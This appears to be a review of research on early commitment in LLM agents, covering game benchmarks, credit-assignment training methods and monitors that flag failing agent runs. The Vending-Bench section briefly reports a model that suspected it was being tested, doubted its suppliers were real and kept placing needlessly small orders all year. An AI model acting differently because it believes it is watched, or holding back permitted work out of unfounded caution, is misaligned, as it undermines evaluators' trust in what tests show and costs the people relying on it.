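Suppose that at turn 30 player A has a score of 18, thanks to an early wonder, and player B has 14. B has turned some citizens into settlers, which lowers its score for now, and has used them to found two extra cities. The eight replays from A's position average 40 points and those from B's average 52, each with a standard error of 2. The combined standard error is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8, so the averages must differ by more than 5.7 for the pair to count. They differ by 12, so it does. The pair is a trap because an agent that chose greedily by score would prefer A's position and finish 12 points lower on average. If B's replays had averaged 44, the difference would have been only 4 and the pair would not have counted.

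### How often the score misleads

Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement in seven other games, using each game's visible running total as the score. Trap rates ranged from 8% to 68%.

| Game | Visible score | Trap rate | Where traps were most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% | Similar throughout (5% to 11%) |
| Catan | Victory points on show | 14% | First tenth of the game (25%) |
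| Chess | Value of the pieces | 16% | 20–30% of the way through (21%) |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% | 30–40% (23%) |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% | First tenth (55%) |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% | First tenth (73%) |
| Go, small board | Area held | 39% | 40–50% (58%) |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% | 20–40% (72%) |

In Freeciv, the trap rate fell steadily from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last. But traps were most common at the start in only three of the eight games, so the pattern doesn't hold for long games in general.

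If the score carried no information about the future, the leader would finish behind in about half of all pairs, giving a trap rate near 50%. Freeciv's 55% therefore shows that the score in the first few turns is almost useless for predicting the outcome. It doesn't show that the choices that raise the score do harm. In Othello, by contrast, the player with more discs is usually worse off. Strong players often keep few discs in the middle of the game because this tends to leave them more moves. In most of the smaller games, weak or deliberately error-prone programs made all the moves, before and after the saved position, so the trap rates might change under good play.

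All these pairs compare positions from different games, so a player may have had a better future because it started on better land. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared runs in which their agent started from the same saved game and had reached the same turn. The run that was ahead finished behind in 23% of pairs at turns 10 to 29, 22% at turns 50 to 69 and 7% from turn 90 on. These runs differ only in what the agent did, so they are better evidence about choices. However, each run has only one ending, so the leader may have finished behind because of a later blunder and not because its position was already worse. Replaying both positions many times, as in the main measurement, would distinguish these two explanations.

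Longer games may make the score less reliable. In a separate set of ten games at each length, the correlation between current and final score was 0.81 in 60-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games, and the trap rate rose from 30% to 54%. But the trap rate was only 26% in 120-turn games, so length can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether models recognize a trap

Five frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, read descriptions of pairs of Freeciv positions and judged which position in each pair would lead to the better result. They were right 26% to 34% of the time on trap pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, and 79% to 82% of the time on other pairs. Warning them that the visible score can mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs only to between 32% and 38%.

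Below-chance accuracy on traps partly follows from how the researchers selected the pairs. A trap is by definition a pair in which the higher-scoring option is the wrong choice, so anyone who relies on the score will get most traps wrong and most other pairs right. Accuracy on a realistic mix of pairs is more informative. If 26% of pairs are traps, as in the main Freeciv games, always picking the higher-scoring option would be right 74% of the time. GPT-6 Astra would be right about 69% of the time (0.26 × 0.343 + 0.74 × 0.818), so it would do better if it relied on the score alone.

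Liu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,800 pairs whose outcomes they knew from finished games. This judge was right on 77.5% of trap pairs and 88% of the others, or about 85% overall on the same mix of pairs. Its advantage came largely from training on game outcomes. When they trained two copies on the same 3,592 pairs, the copy trained on replay results reached 61% on traps, while the copy trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments reached 39%. Under a different set of Freeciv rules, the full judge's accuracy on traps fell to 59%, so some of what it had learned applied only to the original rules.

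Familiarity with the game also seems to help. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized 33% of traps in Freeciv but 81% in Othello, where books for beginners warn against grabbing discs early. It may have applied that advice too broadly, since it was right on only 49% of ordinary Othello pairs.

### Training an agent on the judge's forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that recognizes traps can help an agent play better. They used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. The agent practised the last 20 turns of the game first, then the last 40, the last 80 and all 120. One version earned its reward from the final score, a second from the current score and a third from the judge.

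To turn the judge's choices into a reward, the researchers had it compare each position with four others whose final scores they knew. If those scores were 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the judge predicted that the position would beat half of them, the forecast would be 25. The agent then received a reward whenever its play raised the forecast. Two other versions used a simpler reward at the start of each full game and switched to the judge at around turn 35.

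| Reward | Gain in the 80-turn phase | Gain in the 120-turn phase | Final score in full games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Current score | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Current score, then judge | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| Final score, then judge | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |

The judge produced by far the largest gain in the 80-turn phase, which starts at turn 40, when traps are still common. But its agent may have had more left to learn, because it had gained about half as much as the final-score agent in the previous phase (3.61 points against 7.11). The advantage disappeared in full games. All the trained agents scored far more than the untrained model's 7.4, but the best agent trained on a mixed reward scored only 0.06 points more than the one trained on current score alone. The agent trained on the judge alone did worst, and opponents wiped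 it out in 9.7% of its games, compared with about 4% for the agents trained on either kind of score.

The judge was weakest in the opening. At turns 10 to 29, its forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.1 with the final score, compared with about 0.35 for the current score. The current score ranked the agent's own positions better than the judge did at every stage of the game, even though the judge was much better on traps. The researchers could use replays to measure what early positions were worth, but the judge learned little from the replays about the first 30 turns, when an early commitment would begin.

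### Plans that agents don't carry out

In Civilization VI, a commercial game that can last more than 300 turns, agents often had the opposite problem from sticking with a bad plan. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 23 full games against the built-in opponents, and the agents won three. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played eight games each, Gemini 3.1 Pro played six and Kimi K2.5 played one.

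The agents' instructions asked for a diary with concrete plans for the next 5 to 10 turns, such as founding a second city. The researchers then scored each agent on the share of its plans it carried out, with half credit for partial completion. Over ten turns, Claude scored 48.2%, GPT 63.2% and Gemini 65.8%. Allowing 20 turns raised the combined score only from 57.7% to 63.4%, so most of the plans unfinished after ten turns were still unfinished after 20.

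The sample is small, with 142 plans from 13 games, and the score doesn't separate forgotten plans from those dropped for good reason. An agent that cancels a planned city because an enemy army has appeared loses as much credit as one that forgets to build the city.

Agents also neglected to look up information. Unlike human players, who see rivals' progress on the screen, these agents saw only what they asked for. Their instructions advised them to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, the agent made no such check in the last 20 turns, although one would have revealed the threat. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that checking would have prevented those defeats, since the agent might have been too far behind to respond.

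Planning a city and never founding it is a different failure from early commitment. Andrews and colleagues call the diary plans commitments, but no later steps build on a city that doesn't exist. The missing checks are closer to the early-commitment account. An agent that doesn't look at its rivals has no reason to revise a strategy that has stopped working, so a reasonable opening choice can become a bad one without the agent noticing.

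The scores also give little support to the idea that the first few dozen turns decided these games. At turn 50, the three main models' average scores were still close, between 92 and 112. By turn 150, Claude averaged 394 and GPT 320, even though the two had founded the same average number of cities by turn 50 and by turn 100. The runs that fell furthest behind in this middle period never caught up, which suggests a point of no return well after the opening.

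### Buildings that agents put off

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *SAGA* for why agents neglect slow investments. Many game-playing agents write a single text plan for their whole empire. When an enemy army approaches, the plan shifts to the emergency, and cities stop building granaries and marketplaces that would have helped later. Their agent system, also called SAGA, writes separate plans for cities, armies, research and other areas and sends each to its own controller, so an emergency changes only the military plan.

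Jin and colleagues compared SAGA with five other designs in ten games each, on a single Freeciv map with the same underlying model. After 150 turns, SAGA averaged 16.3 buildings, while the others averaged between 1.9 and 7.5. It also had the highest average score, 60.7 compared with 47.8 for the next best, although its lead over the two strongest alternatives could be due to chance.

These results only partly support the explanation. If emergencies had diverted the other agents' resources to their armies, those armies should have been strong at the end. But SAGA's army was the strongest, with an average strength of 59.3, while the highest average among the others was 35.9. The other agents may have played worse in every area, or they may have built many units and lost them, which the measure would miss because it counts only surviving units. The buildings were also counted at turn 150, so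 the count can't show whether the neglect began early.

Removing one part of SAGA at a time gives better evidence about commitment. Every six turns, SAGA sets goals with deadlines, such as producing three settlers within ten turns. Without these goals, it had 5.9 technologies instead of 13.4 and 5.9 buildings instead of 16.3, while its army and number of cities were no smaller. Jin and colleagues report that the agent abandoned research midway and switched a city to a new project before finishing the old one. As in Civilization VI, the agent did badly because it didn't stick to its choices long enough.

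One of SAGA's two worst games shows the opposite fault. Under steady attack from barbarians, the agent went on the defensive and stayed there. It kept science spending at 20%, its research stalled, and it slipped from monarchy back to despotism, a more primitive form of government. Defending the cities was probably sensible at first, but the agent kept prioritizing defense at the expense of the rest of the empire.

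A good planning structure also needs a model that can carry out its plans. Liu and colleagues rebuilt SAGA on Qwen3-8B, and it scored 13.2 in their full games, the best of five untrained designs. However, the game interface rejected 42% of its decisions as invalid.

### Deck building and combat

Slay the Spire 2 seems well suited to separating the effects of early design choices from those of later execution. The player fights a series of card battles and collects new cards along the way, so a card chosen on one of the first floors can affect every later fight. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) released 298 completed runs by an agent they built for the game. The game is hard even at the lowest difficulty, where human players win about 16% of the time.

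At that difficulty, the agent won 3 of 10 games without written strategy guides and 6 of 10 with them. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p ≈ 0.37). Even a reliable gain wouldn't show whether the deck or the fighting matters more, because the guides cover both.

One recorded prompt shows an early choice limiting what the agent could do later. When the agent picked a reward card, it noted a "Committed Shiv plan", which relies on many small knife attacks, and it repeated the plan in its notes at a shop, an event and a rest site. By floor 43 it had 35 cards, apparently none of which used poison. One of the guides in the same prompt recommended poison for long fights, but that was no longer an option with this deck. The plan wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a deck built to do everything is often weak at all of it.

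The agent always dies in a fight, whether its deck was weak or it played a good deck badly, so every defeat looks like a combat failure. One of the system's methods for writing new guides starts from fights that went worse than usual against a given enemy, so it could wrongly attribute deck problems to tactics. Researchers could separate the two causes by having a much stronger player fight the remaining battles with the decks from lost runs. If that player usually won, the agent's combat choices were at fault, and if it usually lost, the deck probably was.

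### Good starts that end badly

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test by the company Andon Labs, agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model had runs that collapsed, sometimes after a good start. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or go off on a long digression, and it rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with when the agent's context window (the text a model can take in at once) filled up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them.

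The timing counts against a strict version of the early-commitment account, because if the agent traded well for weeks, the run wasn't already lost at the start. The mechanism can still be much the same as in the website run. An agent that wrongly believes its goods have arrived will base its next decisions on that mistake, whether it makes it on day 3 or day 100.

Newer models do much better. The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best model made about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate reported on Epoch AI's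 *Vending-Bench 2* page.

Late collapses probably don't explain the gap, because GPT-6 Astra's runs seem to have ended fairly close together. The leaderboard lists a margin of $1,074 for its $15,500 average. Four runs ending with $19,000 and one collapsing to $1,500 would produce the same average, but with a standard error of about $3,500. The smaller margin suggests that the model's strategy was mediocre all year, rather than that an occasional disaster lowered its average.

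Claude Fable 5.2 followed a weak strategy but did not collapse. It came only 12th in November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Throughout the year, the model correctly suspected that it was in a test and doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its caution was easy to reverse, since it could have placed a larger order at any time, but it kept costing the agent money for as long as it lasted.

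### How far the results apply outside games

Researchers can replay a Freeciv position because the rules are fixed and the opponents are programs that can play it repeatedly. Shen and colleagues could do something similar with software repairs, where the tests and the computer's state are easy to copy. Nobody can replay the next two years of a software project, because the later requirements depend on customers and competitors. The harm from a poor architecture is therefore harder to measure than the harm from a poor opening, even if both do harm in the same way.

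Visible scores can mislead in other kinds of work too. For example, a program can pass its tests even though its design doesn't suit the next stage. How often this happens can't be inferred from Freeciv's trap rate, and the rates in the eight games differ too much for any single figure to be a safe guess.

Civilization-style games probably exaggerate the importance of early choices, because their designers made growth compound, with each city helping to build the next. Jin and colleagues stopped their games at turn 150 partly because early advantages increasingly decide what happens after that. Fixing a reported bug doesn't compound in this way, but extending a program for months is more like these games.

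The evidence about agents' play is also thin. It comes from 23 games in Civilization VI and, for SAGA, mostly from a single map, and Liu and colleagues trained a small model that couldn't reason before it acted. Their finding about scoreboard traps has broader support, because GPT-6 Astra also misjudged most of the Freeciv traps. But they asked the models to compare two finished descriptions, while an agent in the middle of a game has to think of the alternative itself and might never consider the slower opening that would have left it better off.

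## Why training teaches early decisions poorly

Agents learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores the model's attempts and makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. On long tasks, the score usually comes only at the end. If an agent succeeds after 40 steps, the program has to estimate how much each step contributed. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is hardest for early decisions because so much happens between them and the result.

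The problem is older than language-model agents. In 2019, Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced RUDDER, which moves a delayed reward back to the steps that changed the expected result. The same year, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed hindsight credit assignment, which credits an action according to how much more likely it becomes once the outcome is known.

### One score for the whole run

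A common way to train agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use as their starting point. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run i gets an advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight runs succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful run gets +1.73 and each failed run gets −0.58.

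GRPO gives every step in a run the same score. In the website run, it would have discouraged writing a good web page as strongly as building on a change of directory that the agent hadn't checked. In a successful run, it rewards a pointless search as much as the step that solved the task.

These errors partly cancel out over many runs. Harmless steps appear in successes and failures alike, so their credit averages near zero, while harmful steps appear mostly in failures. GRPO can therefore learn which early decisions are good, but it may need a great many runs.

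If every run in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common early in training. With the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 96.5% of runs failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found useful information, such as signs of progress on the task, in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs.

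### How many runs it takes to judge a choice

Suppose an agent chooses early on between two options, and its chance of success is 0.4 after one and 0.5 after the other. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence, the difference in success rates should be at least two standard errors. The number of runs needed for each option is then

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 4 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 196 runs of each. A late choice that moves the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9 needs only about two runs of each, though the formula is rough for such small numbers.

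The formula depends on the size of a choice's effect, not on its position. Early choices often have smaller effects because later steps can still spoil a good start or rescue a bad one. An early error that always ruins the run is easier to detect. If the right option succeeds with probability p and the wrong one never does, the formula becomes

n = 4(1 − p) / p

Four runs of each are enough when p is 0.5, but it takes 36 when p is 0.1, because even a good start then usually ends in failure. Near the end of the same task, p might be 0.95 for an agent that has done everything right so far, and one run of each would be enough. The same fatal error is therefore harder to learn from at the start of a difficult task than at the end.

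Training groups are usually much smaller than 200 runs. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs each task eight times. If four runs took each option in the first example, the better option would come out ahead only 48% of the time, the worse option would come out ahead 26% of the time, and the two would otherwise tie.

A model also learns general habits across tasks. AdaStep's training covers 160 rounds of 16 tasks, or 20,480 runs in all. If checking the current folder helps on many tasks, the model has far more than 200 chances to learn it. But a choice that matters in only one task may get a single group of eight runs, or none. The 160 rounds contain only 2,560 groups, while the household game ALFWorld has 3,827 tasks, according to Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Depth Before Breadth*.

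### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Lang Feng and colleagues introduced Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) in 2025 to give each step its own credit. It looks for moments when several runs of a task reached exactly the same state, such as the same product page in a simulated shop, and compares what followed. For step t in a run of T steps, the return is

R_t = γ^(T−t) × R

where R is the final reward and γ is a discount, typically 0.95, that makes quick successes count for more. GiGPO then compares this return with those from the same state and adds the result to the GRPO score:

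A_step = (R_t − mean) / std

A = A_run + ω × A_step

The mean and standard deviation now cover only the steps taken from that state, and ω is a fixed weight. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. All runs of a task start in the same state, so the method can always compare their first actions. But each return still depends on everything that happened later in the run.

In a WebShop example from Wang and colleagues, two runs reached the same product page and correctly clicked on the requested flavour. One finished the purchase in 8 steps, while the other browsed more pages and finished in 23. GiGPO gave the identical click an advantage of +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one. A success that comes 15 steps later counts less than half as much (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46), so the click was penalised for the later browsing. In a household task that required cooling a pot, cleaning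 it instead received an advantage of +4.13 in one run because the agent later did the right thing.

AdaStep reduces this noise by replacing the fixed ω with a separate weight for each state:

w = variance of expected returns between actions / total variance of returns

The weight is the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains. It is near 1 if the action largely determines the result, and near 0 if later events do. To estimate it, AdaStep divides the variance in results among runs that took the same action by the total variance, then subtracts that ratio from 1. In the shop example, both clicks then get positive values, +1.07 and +0.35.

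Suppose there is no discounting and that, in both of the choices considered earlier, agents take each option half the time. The early choice, between chances of 0.4 and 0.5, gets a weight of 0.0025 / 0.2475, or about 1%. The late choice, between 0.1 and 0.9, gets 0.16 / 0.25, or 64%. For the early choice, AdaStep removes nearly all the local credit and leaves the run's overall score, which treats every step alike. This keeps the model from learning to prefer the worse option, but does little to teach it which option is better.

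The weight is also hard to estimate from eight runs. Even if two options are equally good and four runs take each, chance differences produce an average weight of 1/7, provided the results aren't all the same. Many states have too few runs for any estimate, so AdaStep keeps the full local credit for them, which worked better in tests than dropping it or using an average weight.

A variant called GACA chooses the weights in a different way. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the paper that introduced it, measures how improbable each of the model's responses was by the model's own estimate. Dividing by the average for the run gives a score c, and the credit is

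A = (1 − λ) × A_run + λ × A_step, with λ = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1

A more surprising response therefore gets more local credit. Which step gets which score matters, because randomly shuffling the scores within each run reduced a small model's ALFWorld success rate from 96.9% to 88.5%. It is less clear why this matters. In a test of 64 states, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that agents chose among more varied actions at high-scoring steps, but found no clear sign that the choice made more difference there.

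### Judging actions in hindsight

Hindsight methods compare how likely an action was when the agent took it with how likely it looks given that the run succeeded:

ρ = P(action | state, success) / P(action | state)

If an agent checks its folder in 20% of all runs but 40% of successful ones, ρ is 2 and the check deserves extra credit. An action with ρ below 1 deserves less credit.

The original method had to train a separate model to estimate the numerator. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, instead adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability that the agent's own model then assigns to the action the agent took. It divides this by the average for all actions in the run, which it uses in place of the action's ordinary probability. With ρ as this ratio, the step's value is ρ × γ^(T−t) × R, and HCAPO adds a normalized version of that value to the GRPO score.

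The substitution can give routine actions extra credit. An action that the agent would have taken anyway has a true ratio of about 1, but it can score above the run's average because the model assigns it a high probability. The method also does little to identify the step that ruined a failed run, because R is zero in a failure and every step therefore has a value of zero, whatever its ratio.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that the ratio can be much simpler to compute. Suppose each action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state. Bayes' rule then gives

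ρ = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the chance of success from the current state and Φ(s′) is the chance from the state that the action leads to. In the early example, the better option raises the chance from an average of 0.45 to 0.5, so ρ is 1.11. In the late example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so ρ is 1.8.

GraphHCA estimates Φ by merging a task's runs into one graph, where runs that reach the same state share a node. It sets Φ to 1 at success and 0 at failure, then works backward, giving each state the discounted average of the Φ values of the states that followed it. A step from state s to state s′ gets credit equal to log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s). A step in a failed run can therefore earn credit if it reached a state from which another run succeeded.

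GraphHCA next standardizes the credit among the actions that runs took from each state. If runs split evenly between two actions, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference. AdaStep would almost ignore the early choice in the example, but GraphHCA gives it the same local credit as the late one. This helps if the estimates rank the options correctly, but with only eight runs they often won't.

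The assumption that only the current state matters fits some early commitments poorly. Suppose two agents are in the same folder with the same files, but one wrongly believes that it is inside the repository. Their chances of success differ, yet a graph that records only the environment treats them as being in the same state. Other methods that match states this way, such as GiGPO, have the same problem. This problem affects errors like the one in the website run.

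### Practising from later starting points

Du and colleagues deal with early decisions more directly. Like Liu and colleagues' Freeciv agent, which practised the end of the game first, their agent starts near the end of a known successful run. Once it can finish reliably from there, the starting point moves back. Moving the starting point back doesn't solve the problem alone, because the final score covers more steps each time.

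Du and colleagues therefore split each attempt into an opening and a continuation. The agent plays several short openings from the same starting point, then several continuations from where each opening ends. An opening's credit is the success rate of its continuations minus the average for all openings. With two openings, if three of four continuations succeed after the first and one of four after the second, the openings get +0.25 and −0.25. The method scores each continuation separately, by comparing it with others that start from the same place.

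This method reduces the influence of a lucky or unlucky ending on the credit for the opening. It needs more runs, a way to restart the environment partway through, and a successful example of each task.

### Gains on short tasks

The table gives success rates for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GACA paper quotes the GRPO and GiGPO figures from Feng and colleagues' original study.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
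|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| Openings and continuations (Du and colleagues) | 96.1% | 82.6% |
| AdaStep | 97.7% | 82.4% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% |

Zhu and colleagues report that GraphHCA outperformed GRPO by up to 24.6 percentage points on ALFWorld, and outperformed the best rival step-level method by up to 4.7 points.

The ranking of the top few methods is unreliable because the studies used different settings. AdaStep allowed 30 steps per WebShop task, while GACA allowed only 15. GACA's figures also come from one training run per model, and its ALFWorld results use the checkpoint that scored best. Their advantage over GRPO is better supported because it also appears when one team runs the methods under the same conditions. But in AdaStep's comparison, GRPO and GiGPO tied at 71.1% on ALFWorld with the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

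These tasks are short. GACA's trained agent averaged about ten steps on ALFWorld, while the median failed terminal run in Zhao and colleagues' study had 27. ALFWorld is also no longer hard for the best large models. GLM-5.2 completed 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks with no special training, though it completed only 23.5% of WebShop tasks.

The tasks also suit methods that match states, because the same states recur often. In a sample of ALFWorld runs, 96.3% of GACA's steps had at least one other step to compare with. Two agents writing a program, however, would rarely have exactly the same files after the first few edits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on repeated states and leave open how to define similar states in other tasks.

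*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level credit on longer research tasks. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary citing the earlier turns it found most important. Training then gives extra credit to cited turns in successful runs. The bonus grows if at least two successful runs and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and disappears if a failed run also cites one. Two searches count as similar if they return many of the same documents, so the states need not match exactly.

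On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, Self-Credit beat the best rival training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. The method also assumes that each turn contributes independently to the outcome. This assumption fits commitments poorly, because their effect depends on the later steps that build on them.

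### Whether the steps that matter come early

Better step-level credit improves results, so it evidently matters which steps training reinforces. This doesn't show that early steps matter most, because the same gains could come from better credit for decisions in the middle or at the end.

There is good evidence that some decisions matter more than others. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 294 states from a search agent's runs and had the agent choose again at each one. After that, the agent always continued with its most probable response, which removed later randomness. At more than half of the states, the new choice had almost no effect on the result. At about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4. If the reward is all or nothing, at least a fifth of the choices at each of these states led to a different result from the rest.

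Like Lee's comparison of repeated runs, this measure can miss a false assumption that the agent makes on every attempt. The 70 tasks also produced only about four states each, which makes it hard to distinguish early states from late ones.

Another method trains an agent only on steps where a different action rescued a failed run. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest replacement actions and judge which looked much better than the original. The agent then continued from each promising replacement, and the researchers kept those that led to success. Training on them raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on 103 GAIA research questions from 35.9% to 49.5%. Without the check for success, the score rose to 43.6%.

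The check kept 671 training examples, compared with 4,126 without it, which suggests that only about one in six promising replacements rescued the run. In a sample of the suspected steps, 26.1% of errors involved using a tool, 25.1% were faulty reasoning and 13.0% were misunderstandings of the task. Misunderstandings probably arise early, but a bad search can happen at any point.

The largest set of corrections comes from Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs and tried four kinds of correction at every step except the last, including a prompt to reflect and an action from a stronger model. They let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 continuations. On AppWorld, a set of coding tasks in simulated apps, the steps where one kind of correction helped most were mostly not the steps where the others did. When the steps within a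 run were ranked by how much each kind helped, the correlations between rankings were only 0.02 to 0.19. If one decision usually settled a run, all four kinds should have helped most at around the same step.

Chance explains some of the disagreement, since there was only about one continuation for each step and kind of correction. The corrections also do different things, so the best moment for a reminder may differ from the best moment for outside help. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most failed runs have one obvious step to fix.

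There is little direct evidence about how credit varies with position in a run. The GACA paper reports how its weights varied over 1,269 steps, but not where in a run the high weights fell. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) does give results by position, but for a model that proposes a series of ideas for solving a problem. When another model used each idea, accuracy was lowest for the first idea (1.3%), highest for the fifth (2.7%) and close to 2% for the rest. These figures measure how useful each idea was, not how much an agent's later steps depended on it. The restarts of failed software repairs are still better evidence about timing, and in those the largest loss came a median of 28% of the way through.

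The 82,000 continuations could help answer the question. Researchers could plot the average benefit of a correction against its position in the run, and compare it with the benefit of restarting from the same step without a correction, since an early restart can help by itself. To learn whether poor credit assignment causes early mistakes, they could train copies of the same model with GRPO and with a step-level method, then compare where their first errors occur. If uniform credit causes these mistakes, the step-level method should reduce early errors more than late ones.

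## Whether a monitor can catch a bad commitment in time

Better training may make early errors rarer, but overseers will still want to catch the ones that remain. A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads an agent's run as it happens and raises an alarm if the run seems to be failing. In the website run, alarms at step 3 and step 20 would score the same on accuracy alone, but the later one would be much less useful.

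### Reading a run before it ends

Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor on the terminal runs they had labelled. They took 300 failed and 300 successful runs, cut them off at various points, and gave the resulting 2,659 partial runs to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the model to judge whether each run had already locked in, without telling it how the run had ended.

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but its recall, the share of locked-in runs it caught, was low. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead over lock-in was zero steps. This is partly because the monitor was asked whether lock-in had already happened, so any earlier alarm was labeled wrong. A monitor asked whether the agent was relying on something it hadn't checked might give more warning.

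In one version of the test, the monitor knew only the task's name. In the other, it also knew the task's main requirements, and this raised its recall:

| Cause of the decisive error | Caught with the name only | Caught with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All failures | 18.2% | 28.8% |

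A problem in the environment, such as a missing program, is visible in the agent's behavior because commands fail and the agent tries again. A false premise often leaves no such sign, since the steps that follow it make sense if the premise is true. Someone who knows only that the website task is called "git-workflow-hack" will see an agent writing one good page after another. Knowing that the site must be inside an existing repository would give them a reason to ask whether /app is that repository, but not the answer, which may be why the monitor still missed about two-thirds of the false premises. It could only read the log, while a monitor with access to the terminal could have checked the folder.

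False alarms on the early parts of successful runs stayed at 2% to 3%, but half the runs in the test were failures. When failures are rarer, a larger share of alarms will be false. For example, if one run in 20 fails, a monitor that catches 28.8% of failing runs and wrongly flags 2.5% of successful ones will be right in about 38% of its alarms. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also reports low precision when failures are rare, and recommends using such monitors to decide which runs people should review first.

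### Finding the mistake with the whole run in view

Models struggle to find the first mistake even when they can read the whole run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the best of six frontier models named the right step in 26.8% of flawed software runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3% of flawed computer-use runs (GPT-5.5). The best results rose to 48.7% and 54.2% when answers within three steps of the right one counted as correct.

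Rahman and colleagues say that judging whether a run contains any mistake is far easier. They measured this with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the best scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use. But 51% of the software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs in the test contained a mistake, so flagging every run would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%, only about 2.5 points lower. In software, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the runs with a mistake, but judging from its precision, it also flagged about 55% of the runs without one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only about 17% of the runs without a mistake, but it missed 68% of the runs with one.

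Early errors seem to be the hardest to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed coding runs, found the labelled error in 19% to 26% of cases when it fell in the first fifth of the run, and in 54% to 57% when it fell near the middle. When the method chose the wrong step, it chose one that was too late 81% of the time, by 14.5 steps on average. It tended to pick the step where a flawed plan first showed up in the code. To catch an early commitment in time, a live monitor would have to detect the flawed plan before it reached the code.

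Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, to mark each step of a run as correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, so a model that approves everything can appear accurate. To prevent this, the reward for flawed runs multiplies the share of correct steps that Scout approves by the share of wrong steps that it catches. A model that approves everything gets 1 for the first share and 0 for the second, so its reward is 0 rather than the 0.5 that averaging would give. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates the first mistake in a run better than the much larger models do, including in scientific tasks it never saw in training.

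They also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, a set of biology problems. The Terminal-Bench gain equals seven or eight more tasks solved out of 89.

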